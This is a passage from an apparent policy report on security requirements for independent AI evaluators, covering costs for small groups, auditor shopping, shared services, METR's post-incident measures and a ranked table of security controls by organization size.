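Strict security requirements are hardest for small groups to meet. One full-time security engineer would be a fifth of the staff at a five-person organization, compared with 1% at a 100-person one. New groups may also be stuck if a company requires a Type II report before granting access, because they may need that access to attract the funding that would pay for the controls.

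Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access, but warn that security concerns may be stifling outside evaluation. They cite a British government paper from September 2025, which found that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because of these concerns.

Strict security requirements can also let a company choose its evaluator. If only three of 12 evaluators meet them, the company can pick the friendliest. It can also cite security to turn away a critic, since almost any small group has some weakness. Even a company that acts in good faith could end up with evaluators who share funders and blind spots.

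Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Several of them work for evaluators that would gain from more auditing, but the problem they describe is well known in accounting.

Security requirements would be fairer if they depended on the access each evaluator has. A group that sends prompts through a page on the developer's own site needs much less security than one that holds a key to a reduced-safeguard model. Relaxing the requirements for everyone would be a mistake, because one serious leak could lead developers to cut off careful evaluators along with careless ones. The developer should publish its requirements, let an outside assessor apply them, and hold its own contractors to the same standard. If a developer rejects an evaluator for lacking a control but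 gives broader access to a contractor that also lacks it, security isn't the real reason for the rejection.

### Shared standards, services and funding

Hurel and colleagues propose common definitions of access and agreed practices for granting, monitoring and ending it. They also want companies and evaluators to share signs of attacks on evaluators' access, much as technology companies share information about terrorist content. An evaluator that learned of the March theft within a week could have checked its own experimental servers.

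Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at several tiers, under a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They also favor consortia and subcontracting. These arrangements could help small groups. For example, a team of five interpretability specialists might qualify for a lower tier on its own, or work on a sensitive model inside a larger evaluator's systems. In the second case, the evaluator would have some power over the team, so the contract should protect the team's right to disagree in the final report.

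Some shared tools already have outside support. OpenMined says a multi-year commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports its work on secure evaluation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to research confidential testing jointly with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

Funders could also pay for security engineers whom several groups share. Five ten-person groups could share two engineers, whom none of the groups could easily afford alone. The engineers' access to each group's systems would have to be limited, or anyone who compromised one engineer could get into all five.

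### What METR added after its incidents

METR regarded both of its 2026 incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. By July 30, it had hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. It bought more help from its consultant, Calif, which also ran simulated attacks. It shut down systems it no longer needed and began regular reviews of who might attack it and how.

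Two full-time security staff would be about one in 15 employees at an organization of METR's size. That is a large share, but METR holds secrets of four competing developers. Shutting down old systems is the easiest step for other groups to copy, because turning off a forgotten server costs almost nothing and removes every flaw in it.

Smaller groups could also adopt some of METR's earlier controls. METR enrolls its dedicated administrator accounts in Google's Advanced Protection Program, which adds stricter login checks. It encrypts certain sensitive files so that only approved devices can open them, and it checks references and backgrounds before hiring.

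### Which controls to buy first

The following order draws on METR's controls, RAND's levels and the incidents of 2026. Nobody has tested it as a whole. METR hasn't published its security budget, and few suppliers' prices are comparable, so most of the costs are rough estimates in staff time. A group of 25 should also have everything on the list for a group of five, and a group of 100 should have everything on all the lists.

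| Order | Start at | Control | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 people | Refuse or delete sensitive material that the work doesn't need | Nobody can steal what the group doesn't have | An afternoon, then an hour a month |
| 2 | 5 people | Hardware keys for email and other important accounts, with no password as a backup | They stop fake login pages | Two keys per person, at tens of dollars each |
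| 3 | 5 people | One person in charge of security, a deputy, and a list of all accounts and API keys | Someone must be able to cancel access on a weekend | A few hours a month |
| 4 | 5 people | A separate API key for each project, with a spending limit and an end date | A stolen key does less damage | An hour per project |
| 5 | 5 people | Automatic updates and disk encryption on every work laptop | Attackers can easily exploit old flaws | A day to set up |
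| 6 | 25 people | A central login that accepts only approved devices | Nobody can keep track of everyone's accounts by hand | Subscriptions and a few weeks of setup |
| 7 | 25 people | Barriers between sensitive projects, enforced by software | Most staff don't need most secrets | Slower collaboration |
| 8 | 25 people | An organization-owned server for experiments | Researchers have less reason to use their own | Part of an engineer's time |
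| 9 | 25 people | Central logs, with a few alerts that someone has to answer | Thefts end sooner | Several hours a week |
| 10 | 25 people | A yearly outside test, then a full-time security hire | Staff overlook their own mistakes | A consultant's fee, then a salary |
| 11 | 100 people | A security team that covers nights and weekends | Attackers don't keep office hours | Several salaries |
| 12 | 100 people | Two-person approval for the most sensitive access, and monitoring for insider theft | Colleagues no longer all know one another | Delays, and some loss of trust |
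| 13 | 100 people | A SOC 2 Type II report | Several clients can rely on one audit | An auditor's fee and months of record keeping |

Deleting unnecessary material comes first because it makes every later control easier to apply. The next four items stop or limit common attacks, and a group of five could put them in place in about a week. Barriers between projects can wait until a group is larger, since five people who share a room will probably overhear one another, but a confidential source's name needs its own restrictions from the first day.

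The SOC 2 report comes last because it documents controls but doesn't replace them. A smaller group may need one earlier if a developer requires it, but the group should still buy the hardware keys first.

What a group holds can matter more than its size. A policy institute with 100 staff and no model access may never need items 12 and 13. A five-person evaluator needs the central login, the organization-owned server and the alerts in place before it receives a key to a model with reduced safeguards. If it can't afford them, it should ask the developer to host the test.
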